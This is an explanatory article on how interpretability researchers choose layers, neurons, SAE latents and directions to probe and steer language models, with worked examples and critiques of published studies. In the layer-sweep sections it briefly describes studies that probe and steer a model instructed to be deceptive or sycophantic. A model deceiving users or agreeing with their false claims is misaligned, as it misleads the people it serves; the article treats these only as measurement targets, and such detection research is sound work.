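# Choosing which layers and neurons to examine in neural network interpretability

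## Units, layers and what researchers select them for

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network between its input and its output. The network receives an image or a piece of text as numbers. Each layer (one stage of the computation) uses arithmetic to turn the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer produces a label or a next word. Researchers call each number computed along the way a neuron, or unit, and its value on a particular input its activation.

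Anyone with a copy of the network can record every activation, but there are far too many to look at, and most have no obvious meaning on their own. So in every study, researchers first pick a layer, then pick neurons or combinations of neurons within it. These choices heavily affect what they later report about the network.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI famously singled out one neuron in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, with no labels marking them as favourable or unfavourable. The model read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, predicted the next byte, and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 neurons.

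Radford and colleagues trained a probe to find out whether the 4,096 numbers encoded sentiment. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. They used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the classifier's weights and pushes most of them to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the probe used surprisingly few neurons, and that one neuron tracked sentiment almost by itself.

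On IMDB film reviews, a simple threshold on that one neuron gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons together. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that nearly everything the model retained about sentiment was contained in a single number. They also fixed the neuron's value while the model generated text. At +1 the model wrote positive reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it wrote complaints, though some contained cheerful sentences.

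In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) retrained the same model's sentiment classifier with and without the sentiment neuron. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies in per cent.

| Reviews | All neurons | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
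| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy on the Treebank rises slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 neurons at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of the random groups outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. The comparison favors the groups, since each has 100 neurons, and it is still striking that one neuron comes so close. But the results in the table are hard to reconcile with the idea that sentiment was stored in one place, because much of the information was available in other neurons.

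They also found that the results depend on when activations are recorded. Like Radford and colleagues, they normally took activations at the end of the review. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank test example lowered the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. A classifier that used activations averaged over the whole text still reached 89.13%. The activations at the end of a short text apparently reflect its last words much more than its overall sentiment.

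In the deletion experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from their classifier's inputs but did not change the language model. Their result is about where one can read sentiment, and it does not contradict the observation that fixing the neuron's value changes what the model writes.

### What counts as a unit

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example of how a neuron gets its activation. Suppose the previous layer has three neurons with activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron of interest has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The neuron multiplies, adds, and applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative results into zero:

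$$\text{ReLU}(0.34 \cdot 0.2 - 0.02 \cdot 0.4 + 1.01 \cdot 0.6) = 0.67$$

Two other neurons in the same layer, with different weights, have activations of 1.57 and 0 (the sum for the last one is about −3.02, which ReLU sets to 0). The layer's activations for this input are therefore (0.67, 1.57, 0). Another input would give different activations. Over a whole dataset, each neuron produces a long list of activations, and most selection methods work from these lists.

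In convolutional networks, the classic design for images, a unit slides a filter across the picture and produces a grid of numbers, one for each position. Some researchers call the whole grid a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position in it. In what follows, a neuron in a convolutional network means the whole channel.

Researchers call a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer a direction, and treat it as a single unit. With the weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0, the layer above has an activation of 0.6 · 0.67 + 0.8 · 1.57 = 1.66 along that direction. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others.

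Most current language models are transformers, and a layer of a transformer contains more than one list of numbers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it twice. One addition comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the residual stream after layer *i* is

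$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where **a** is the output of the attention block, **m** is the output of the MLP, and **r**⁽⁰⁾ is the initial encoding of the token. When people speak of the neurons of a language model they usually mean a wider list of numbers inside the MLP, just before a matrix mixes them down to the width of the residual stream. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of these numbers separately, which gives some reason to hope that individual ones mean something. The residual stream offers no such reason. One could rotate its axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same output.

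Directions therefore matter more in the residual stream, and somebody has to find them. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that takes a vector **x** of *n* activations, turns it into a much longer list **f** of *M* numbers that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds the original from that list:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

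Here σ is a function such as ReLU, and the SAE learns **W** and **b**. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and active entries in **f**. Each column of **W**_dec is a direction in the original layer, and the matching entry of **f** gives its strength on the current input. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call these learned directions latents. They reserve "feature" for concepts that the language model itself may represent, because the two may not match.

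### The size of the search

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gives an idea of the numbers. The Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma 2*, list 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide. The model's configuration file, Hugging Face's *gemma-2-2b / config.json*, puts the width of each MLP at 9,216, which makes 26 × 9,216 = 239,616 MLP neurons. (The Gemma Team's own table has 18,432, exactly double. Probably it counts both of the numbers that the model multiplies together to get each neuron's activation.)

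Examining each neuron for one minute would take a person about 4,000 hours, or two working years. Each neuron also takes a new value at every token, so a 500-token text yields about 120 million activations.

SAEs make the list longer. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of the 26 layers. Their smallest SAEs have about 16,400 latents each, or roughly 1.28 million in total for this model. Their largest have about a million latents each.

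Concepts may depend on groups of neurons, which are much harder to search than single neurons because 239,616 neurons form about 28.7 billion pairs and roughly 10⁴⁷ groups of ten. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) point out that finding the right group by removal would mean trying every possible combination, which is an NP-hard problem. No known algorithm solves all cases of such a problem in reasonable time, so every practical method approximates. Many score each neuron separately and keep the top *k*. Some use beam search, which extends a few promising groups step by step and drops the rest. Others cluster neurons with similar activations and remove one cluster at a time.

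These shortcuts can miss neurons whose information is duplicated elsewhere. Suppose two neurons carry the same information and either one is enough. Removing one changes nothing, so a method that tests neurons one at a time scores both near zero, even though removing both would noticeably hurt performance. The table above includes a similar case, in which the classifier performs almost as well without the sentiment neuron because other neurons compensate.

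### Why a single neuron may be the wrong unit

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Feucht and Bau describe work by Wes Gurnee and coauthors that found neurons in the early layers of language models that respond to an assortment of rare word sequences, and neurons in middle layers that respond to one thing, such as Python code. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then takes part in many directions, which works tolerably as long as few concepts are present at once. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) rightly calls superposition a hypothesised cause. As the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses,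 polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one theory of it. Take a layer with two neurons and two concepts, one along the direction (0.7, 0.7) and the other along (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts because neither direction lines up with a single neuron, but this isn't superposition, since the layer has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

The main argument for working with directions, and with SAE latents in particular, is that neurons can be polysemantic, but this argument is weaker than it looked a few years ago. Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on sentences that need a singular or a plural verb ("The parents … are"). They scored every unit, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced all the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

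Using the neurons inside the MLPs required about a hundredth as many units as using the outputs of the same MLPs, after the mixing matrix. With a better scoring method, around 200 neurons preserved the preference almost completely, making plain neurons comparable to SAE latents. Neurons may therefore have a bad reputation partly because researchers looked for them at the wrong point in the layer. However, the result concerns only how few units suffice on a narrow grammatical task, and a neuron can be one of the 200 without having a meaning anyone could put into words.

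### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

A study of this kind involves choosing a layer, a kind of unit (neurons, SAE latents or other directions) and the particular units to keep. Radford and colleagues had only one layer, so they did not have to choose one. They studied individual neurons and used an L1 penalty to select which ones to keep.

Which units and layers to examine depends on the purpose. Some researchers want to tell from the activations whether a concept is present in the input. They can use probes for this, and they need units whose activations track the concept, whether or not the network uses those units. Others want to change the network's behaviour or learn what it depends on, and they have to intervene on the network.

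The two standard interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero, its average, or another reference value. In an image classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, zeroing a single unit that responds to snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. Steering adds to the activations along a direction to push the output towards or away from a concept. Holding the sentiment neuron at +1 is a cruder method related to steering, since it overwrites the activation instead of adding to it.

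A unit that tracks a concept does not necessarily affect the output, since a probe can pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Sajjad and colleagues note that methods which trace a prediction back to neurons don't show what concept, if any, those neurons represent. The sentiment neuron both tracks a concept and affects the output, which is part of why it became famous, but this shouldn't be expected of units in general. Researchers therefore have two families of scores for ranking units. One measures how closely a unit follows a concept over a dataset, and the other measures how the output changes when the unit is changed.

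Researchers often present what they selected as an "explanation map", which can mean either a heat map or a catalogue. A heat map marks the regions of one input that lie behind an output, such as the patch of snow in a photograph that the classifier labels "ski resort", and may not name any concept. A catalogue links units to concepts across a whole dataset, with entries like "this unit: snow". An entry can be based entirely on activations that rise and fall with the concept, without anyone having changed the unit to see what the network does.

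## Choosing the layer

Unlike Radford and colleagues, someone looking for a sentiment unit in Gemma-2-2B has to choose among 26 layers. Some methods have a conventional choice. For example, Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps for image classifiers, normally uses the last convolutional layer. In most studies of language models, researchers score every layer and keep the best.

### The layer sweep

Layer sweeps go back to Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). As Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, recount, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, to predict the class of the picture. One probe per layer gives a curve of how easily a concept can be read at each depth, and researchers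 now use the peak of that curve to choose a layer. A typical sweep goes like this:

1. Run a labelled probing dataset through the network and record the activations at every layer. For text, average them over the tokens or take the last token, so that each example gives one vector per layer.
2. At each layer, split the examples into five groups. Train a probe on four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has served once as the test. The average of the five scores is the layer's cross-validated score.
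3. Keep the layer with the highest score, or the earliest one if several tie.

Bajwa and Poesio ran such a sweep on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, for three behaviours: deception, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that the stakes are high. For deception, they gave the model the same true statement twice, once after telling it to be honest and once after telling it to be deceptive. They cut off the last five words so that the statement could still end up true or false.

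The probe in their sweep is just a difference between two averages. If μ⁺ is the average activation vector over texts with the behaviour and μ⁻ the average over texts without it, the direction is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

and a text with activations **x** gets the score θ · **x**. Their rule keeps the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. For n⁺ texts with the behaviour and n⁻ without it, and leaving ties aside,

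$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the text with the behaviour scores higher}}{n^+ \, n^-}$$

Suppose two deceptive texts score 3 and 1, and two honest texts score 2 and 0. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four pairs of one deceptive and one honest text, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't require a threshold above which a text counts as deceptive, which helps when comparing scores with different scales.

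The rule gave layer 12 for deception (AUROC 1.000), layer 19 for sycophancy (0.940) and layer 20 for high stakes (0.949). Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex concepts form later in the network, which is plausible, but three behaviours are too few to establish it. The chosen depth also doesn't transfer well between models. McKenzie and colleagues, who built the high-stakes dataset, had chosen layer 31 of 80 in a larger model, which is 39% of the way through, compared with 62.5% for layer 20 of 32. They also ranked layers by accuracy instead of AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model.

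If a sweep would take too much compute, the middle of the network is a reasonable first guess. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that intermediate layers often gave more useful representations than the last one. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell pairs of emotions apart and found that accuracy generally rose towards the middle layers and dropped slightly at the end.

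### When many layers score about the same

For deception, layers 11 to 20 performed almost equally well, each with an AUROC of at least 0.996. Layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000, and layer 12 was selected because it comes first, so the result is less precise than it looks.

Bajwa and Poesio kept 80% of their 306 facts for training, so the sweep had about 245 examples of each kind. If one deceptive example scores below every honest one, the AUROC falls by 1/245, or about 0.004. This is as large as the difference between the best and worst of the ten layers on the plateau, so another random split of the data could easily have given a different best layer. "Layers 11 to 20" would describe the finding better than "layer 12".

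Probe accuracy varied even less across layers in Choi and Weber's results for Gemma-2-9B, with an average above 0.9 at each of the 42 layers. Choi and Weber mainly used layer 20, where accuracy peaked, to illustrate that model, but the sweep gives little reason to prefer it to neighbouring layers. In Mistral-7B, where accuracy ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89, a sweep can at least rule out the early layers.

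Layers that tie on one dataset may still differ on another. At layer 12, the difference-of-averages probe reached an AUROC of 0.992 on a new set of deception examples built much like the training data, where only the system prompt separates honest from deceptive cases. On role-playing scenarios, where the answers themselves differ, none of the five probes that Bajwa and Poesio tried at this layer exceeded 0.706. Layer 17 might have done better or worse, but we can't tell from the original sweep because its scores were too close to the maximum to separate the layers.

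### Selecting and reporting on the same data

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If a network has 32 layers, each with a true probe accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 100 examples, the measured accuracy at each layer has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about 88% on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

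The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers on the training set alone. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) looked for a direction that makes language models explain things by analogy, and split 1,000 topics into 600 for finding the direction, 100 for choosing the layer and 300 for the final test. The test topics therefore didn't influence the choice of layer, but Xu tried five steering strengths on them and reported the best, which apparently reintroduces some of the same bias.

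In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce the errors that speech recognisers make on disadvantaged groups of speakers. They searched over models, layers, directions and strengths, then reran 22 selected settings. Errors fell in 18 of them, and in nine the 95% interval for the change lay entirely below zero. The largest reduction was less than 0.7 percentage points. They warn that 18 out of 22 is not an unbiased estimate of how often the method works, because they had picked most of these settings for looking promising.

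### Does the best layer for reading also steer best?

People who want to steer a model often run a probe sweep and then steer at the layer where the probe performs best. The doubts about this have a precedent in research on editing facts. Researchers had used causal tracing to find the layers where a language model seemed to store a fact, and had then changed the weights in those layers to alter the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the tracing results gave almost no indication of which layer would be best to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers other than those where tracing had placed the fact.

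Editing weights differs from steering, so this does not settle the question for steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared reading and steering in three models that take text, audio and images. For reading, they trained emotion probes on audio or images and measured how well the probes worked on text. For steering, they computed a direction for each emotion at every layer, added it at that layer while the model wrote, and used a separate classifier to measure how much more of the emotion the text expressed. The sweep for the first model alone took 16,800 generated texts.

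The table gives the best layers, numbered from 0, with their relative depth in brackets (0 is the first layer and 1 the last). The last column gives the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and steering effect.

| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
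| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best layers for reading are spread over most of the network, from 0.29 to 1.00 of its depth, while the best layers for steering all fall between 0.48 and 0.74. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy is a mistake, and recommend steering in this middle-to-late band for any architecture.

The evidence reasonably supports the first conclusion, though the separation is less clean than the peaks suggest. Wang and colleagues had required either a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models met the distance criterion but not the correlation one, so steering did tend to work somewhat better at layers where the probe was more accurate. The distance also depends on the exact position of each peak. In Qwen, a rule that took the earliest layer within 5% of the probe's best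 accuracy would have chosen layer 20, where steering worked best.

The recommended band has weaker support. When Wang and colleagues steered MiniCPM towards joy at four layers at once, they found no detectable effect (+0.022, 95% interval −0.064 to +0.122). A "best layer for steering" means little in a model that hardly responds to steering, and without MiniCPM the evidence for the band comes from two models.

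Their headline result, that steering towards joy was about 26 times as strong in the middle of Qwen as at layer 27, compares four layers with one. Steering raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.549 at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together, by 0.152 at layer 18 alone, and by 0.021 at layer 27 alone. The factor of 26 is therefore roughly a factor of 7 from moving to a better layer, times 3.6 from using four layers instead of one. With only 30 prompts, even the factor of 7 is uncertain, since the 95% intervals for layers 18 and 27 overlap.

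There is still a good reason to expect layer 27 to steer badly: it is the last layer, so no later layer can develop the change. Wang and colleagues looked into this with the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations directly into a ranking of possible next words. In the typical case, the name of the target emotion first entered the top 50 at layer 23. They suggest that steering works best when the model has formed the concept but hasn't yet settled on a word. They turned this into a formula for the steering effect at layer *L*:

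$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(L) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

The first factor requires the probe accuracy to exceed a threshold θ (not the direction θ above), and the second requires more than τ layers to remain. The formula correctly predicted layer 20 for Qwen. It predicted layer 16 for Phi-4, where the measured layer was 15, and layer 10 for MiniCPM, where the measured layer was 19. Wang and colleagues fitted θ and τ separately for each model. Two adjustable numbers can often reproduce the position of one peak, so the failure on MiniCPM is more informative than the two successes.

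Bajwa and Poesio also chose separate layers for reading and steering. To measure steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, asked whether the behaviour was present, and recorded PD, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Then they computed the normalised indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_{\text{steered}} - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

PD⁻ is the average for transcripts without the behaviour, and PD⁺ is the average for transcripts with it. If PD⁻ is −0.8, PD⁺ is 0.4 and steering raises PD⁻ to −0.2, the NIE is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so steering has covered half the gap. For each behaviour, they kept the five neighbouring layers with the highest total.

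| Behaviour | Best layer for reading | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |

The layers match for deception and are nine or ten apart for the other two behaviours. All three steering layers are in the first half of the network. For sycophancy and high stakes, they are between a fifth and a third of the way through, well before the band that Wang and colleagues recommend. The difference from their recommendation could come from the model, the concepts or how each study measured an effect. Wang and colleagues looked at the text the model wrote, while Bajwa and Poesio looked at its answer to a question.

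The choice of measure clearly matters. On real conversations, steering at layers 6 to 10 along the difference-of-averages direction for high stakes pushed the NIE to 1.34 at the highest strength, more than the full gap. When the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, another model rated how strongly they showed the behaviour, and the average rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 10. So "the best layers for steering" here are the best for changing how the model classifies a transcript. A sweep that scored the replies might have found different layers.

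In speech recognition, Bourrel and colleagues found that ranking layers by probe accuracy sometimes agreed with ranking them by error reduction, and sometimes did not. They trained probes to read the speaker's sex, age and accent at every layer of three speech encoders (Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2), then added directions meant to move speakers from a group with more errors towards a group with fewer. For each combination, they compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

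For sex in Whisper, the correlation was .0041, and the best layer was 9 for reading and 23 for steering. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was .643 and the best layers were 13 for reading and 12 for steering, so a probe sweep would have been a good way to choose a layer. But steering reduced errors by tenths of a percentage point at most, and noise can change the ranking of layers when effects are this small. The near-zero correlation for Whisper is therefore weaker evidence that reading and steering are unrelated than the HuBERT result is that they are related.

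A layer that works in one model may not suit another with the same architecture. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied diffusion language models, which start from corrupted text and repair all positions together over many steps. Two of these models, MDLM and SEDD, have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. At layer 7, SEDD spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many SAE latents as MDLM. The two models' latents pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). MDLM's latents were closer to those of DREAM (0.23), a model 56 times its size with a different architecture but the same type of loss.

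These figures describe the latents rather than the best layer, so they are a reason to repeat a sweep for each model but don't show where each model's peak would be. Diffusion models also add a choice of when to steer. In MDLM's deepest layer, half of the rise in topic latents had occurred 2% of the way through the repair process, compared with 23% for sentiment latents.

### Rules that look for the steering layer directly

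The obvious alternative is to sweep by steering outcome: steer at every layer, score the results and keep the winner. Xu did this for 14 models. Another model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for the quality of its analogy (AQ), its fluency (FL) and how well it followed the instruction (IF), and Xu combined the scores in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{3}{1/\text{AQ} + 1/\text{FL} + 1/\text{IF}}$$

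The harmonic mean stays low if any one score is low, so a layer that produces analogies in broken sentences scores poorly. This rule measures what the researcher wants, but its main drawback is that it requires generating and scoring text at every layer.

The best layer can be meaningless here too, because some layer always scores highest. For the three Gemma-2 models without instruction tuning (the later training that makes a model follow requests), no layer produced meaningful steering, and the best scores were only 1.36 to 1.88 out of 5. The sweep still returned layers 2, 5 and 0 as the best.

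Xu also examined a cheaper rule that needs no generated text. One computes the analogy direction at every layer and measures the cosine similarity between the directions at neighbouring layers. In early layers the direction changes quickly, and later it settles down. Xu writes that the best steering layers "consistently fall near this transition". The appendix gives both layers for every model, and these are the figures for the seven instruction-tuned ones:

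| Model | Layers | Best for steering | Transition | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 25 | 46 | 21 |

In all 14 models, the best layer came before the transition, by between 3 and 25 layers. In Gemma-2-2B the distance was 11 layers, more than 40% of the network, which is hard to call near. The rule might therefore help to exclude late layers, but it wouldn't identify the best one. Xu used the full sweep for all reported results.

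Choi and Weber kept the probes but looked at a different part of the curve. To steer an 80-layer Llama model between anger and joy, they computed the rise in probe accuracy from each layer to the next,

$$\Delta\text{acc}_\ell = \text{acc}_\ell - \text{acc}_{\ell-1}$$

and steered at the three layers with the largest rises. Their reasoning is that a sharp rise marks a point where the network has just added a lot of information about the emotion. Suppose the accuracies at seven successive layers are 0.55, 0.58, 0.75, 0.86, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90. The usual rule would choose the seventh layer, and this one chooses the second, third and fourth. It therefore tends to select earlier layers than the peak does, which fits the cases above in which steering worked best before the probe peaked.

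The rule is less reliable when accuracy plateaus. In a model like Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy is high from the first layer on, the largest rises may be mostly noise, because the difference between two noisy accuracies is noisier than either one. Choi and Weber use three layers partly for this reason, since a single chance spike could determine the choice if they used only one.

All these rules give one answer per concept, but Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue in *Where to Steer* that the best layer also depends on the input. They steered models at several strengths on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's personality and behaviour. They measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer plotted against steering strength. The best layer for an individual question differed from the best overall layer by an average of 3.8 layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat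 (32 layers) and 6.5 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers). Using each question's own best layer would have raised steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model.

Those gains are an upper bound, because finding the best layer for a question requires steering at every layer and checking the results against the target answer. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from the question's text, which a separate embedding model first converts into a vector. They found the best layer for each training question by trying every layer. For a new question, they steer the model at the predicted layer.

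With a standard difference-of-averages direction, steerability rose from 1.259 to 1.502 (19%) in Llama and from 1.493 to 1.675 (12%) in Qwen. The share of questions on which steering pushed in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen. These results are better than with a fixed layer but far below the ceiling. Gadgil and colleagues say that their predictors are only moderately accurate, probably because there was little training data, but that the second- or third-best layer can still beat a fixed one.

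### Why a change at one layer can fade

A steering vector enters the network at one layer, and every later layer responds to it. The formula for the residual stream shows what can happen. If someone adds a vector **v** after layer *i*, the difference between the steered and unsteered activations after a later layer *j* is

$$\Delta\mathbf{r}^{(j)} = \mathbf{v} + \sum_{k=i+1}^{j} \left(\Delta\mathbf{a}^{(k)} + \Delta\mathbf{m}^{(k)}\right)$$

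where Δ**a** and Δ**m** are the changes in what the attention blocks and MLPs add. The vector **v** itself stays in the sum. But if the later layers respond by adding something that points the other way, the total shrinks.

Bourrel and colleagues observed a striking case in Wav2Vec2. They added a male-to-female direction at layer 4 for recordings of male speakers. At the next layer, the share of these recordings that a probe classified as female jumped from 8.09% to 99.87%. At the last layer it was 40.56%, compared with 39.67% without steering, so almost nothing was left. The recogniser also made slightly more errors than before. (The probe at the last layer was evidently poor, as it misclassified two in five male speakers even without steering, and it may have missed part of what remained.)

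A change at one layer can persist. In Whisper, a similar intervention raised the share from 5.13% to 96.53% at the last layer, but the error rate fell by only 0.237 percentage points. A lasting change in a probe's readings therefore doesn't guarantee a useful effect.

Steering at several layers renews the shift in activations before later layers can cancel it. If each layer removes a fifth of the shift it receives, a shift of size 1 added at layer 4 shrinks to about 0.01 by layer 24. Adding further shifts of the same size at layers 10, 16 and 22 keeps the total above 0.3, so every layer after the fourth receives a noticeably altered input.

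This may be why Wang and colleagues got a much larger effect from four layers than from one. But they used the same strength at each layer, so the total dose was also larger, and we can't tell from this comparison whether persistence or the larger dose caused the difference. Their tests on pairs of layers help a little. For joy, 8 of 12 pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their layers' separate effects, as did 7 of 12 for anger. For sadness, half of the pairs did worse than the best single layer.

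Gadgil and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they steered at the top two or three predicted layers. On multiple-choice questions, steering at two layers worked best with the difference-of-averages direction, while steering at one layer worked best with a method that computes a new direction for each input. When the models wrote longer answers, steering at two or three layers generally worked better than steering at one.

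## Scoring units by how closely they follow a concept

Choosing a layer still leaves thousands of neurons to examine. As in a layer sweep, researchers record activations on a labelled probing dataset, then compute an association score for each neuron, which measures how closely its activations follow the labels. They rank the neurons by this score and keep the top *k*. The scores only measure how well a concept can be read from each neuron.

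In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) write six of these scores in one notation, where *z*(*n*, *w*) is the activation of neuron *n* on token *w* and *R*(*n*, 𝒞) is the neuron's score for a concept 𝒞.

The scores can disagree even on a tiny dataset. Suppose four tokens are names of cities and four are not, and two neurons have these activations:

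| Neuron | On the four cities | On the other four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron A separates the two groups perfectly, though not by much. Neuron B responds strongly to one city and to nothing else.

### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest score subtracts a neuron's average activation on tokens without the concept (𝒞̂) from its average on tokens with it:

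$$R(n, \mathcal{C}) = \mu(\mathcal{C}) - \mu(\hat{\mathcal{C}})$$

This method is called Probeless because it doesn't involve training a probe. Bajwa and Poesio's direction θ comes from the same subtraction, so a Probeless ranking sorts the entries of that vector. Many researchers sort by absolute value, since a neuron whose activation drops whenever a city appears is as informative as one whose activation rises.

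Probeless ranks B first, with 2.25 against 1 for A, because B has a single activation of 9 and averages are sensitive to outliers. The score also favours neurons whose activations are generally large. Sajjad and colleagues report that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and that z-normalisation can help. Z-normalisation subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which is 0.5 for A and about 2.98 for B. The differences then become 2 and 0.76, so A ranks first.

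Intersection over union (IoU) ignores how strong an activation is once it passes a threshold δ. It divides the number of tokens where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these holds:

$$R(n, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\sum_w \mathbb{1}[z(n,w) > \delta \ \text{and}\ w \in \mathcal{C}]}{\sum_w \mathbb{1}[z(n,w) > \delta \ \text{or}\ w \in \mathcal{C}]}$$

With δ = 1.5, neuron A is active on exactly the four cities and scores 4/4 = 1. Neuron B is active on one of the four and scores 0.25.

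IoU's weakness is that it depends on the activation threshold. With δ = 5, neuron A is never active and scores 0, so B ranks first again. Mu and Andreas, who used IoU to describe neurons in image and language networks, set the threshold at a percentile of each neuron's activations. NeuroX, a software toolkit for neuron analysis, uses a fixed default of 0.05. A percentile threshold makes every neuron active equally often, which limits how high a neuron can score. If a neuron is active on 1% of tokens and the concept is present on 10%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every activation falls on the concept. Network Dissection, which labels the units of image networks, also uses IoU.

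Suau and coauthors avoided choosing a threshold by treating a neuron's activation as a prediction of the concept and computing its average precision. They ranked the tokens from highest to lowest activation and, going down the list, measured what fraction of the tokens so far had the concept. Only the order of the activations matters, so the neuron's scale doesn't affect the result.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation *a* reduces uncertainty about the label *b*:

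$$I(a; b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

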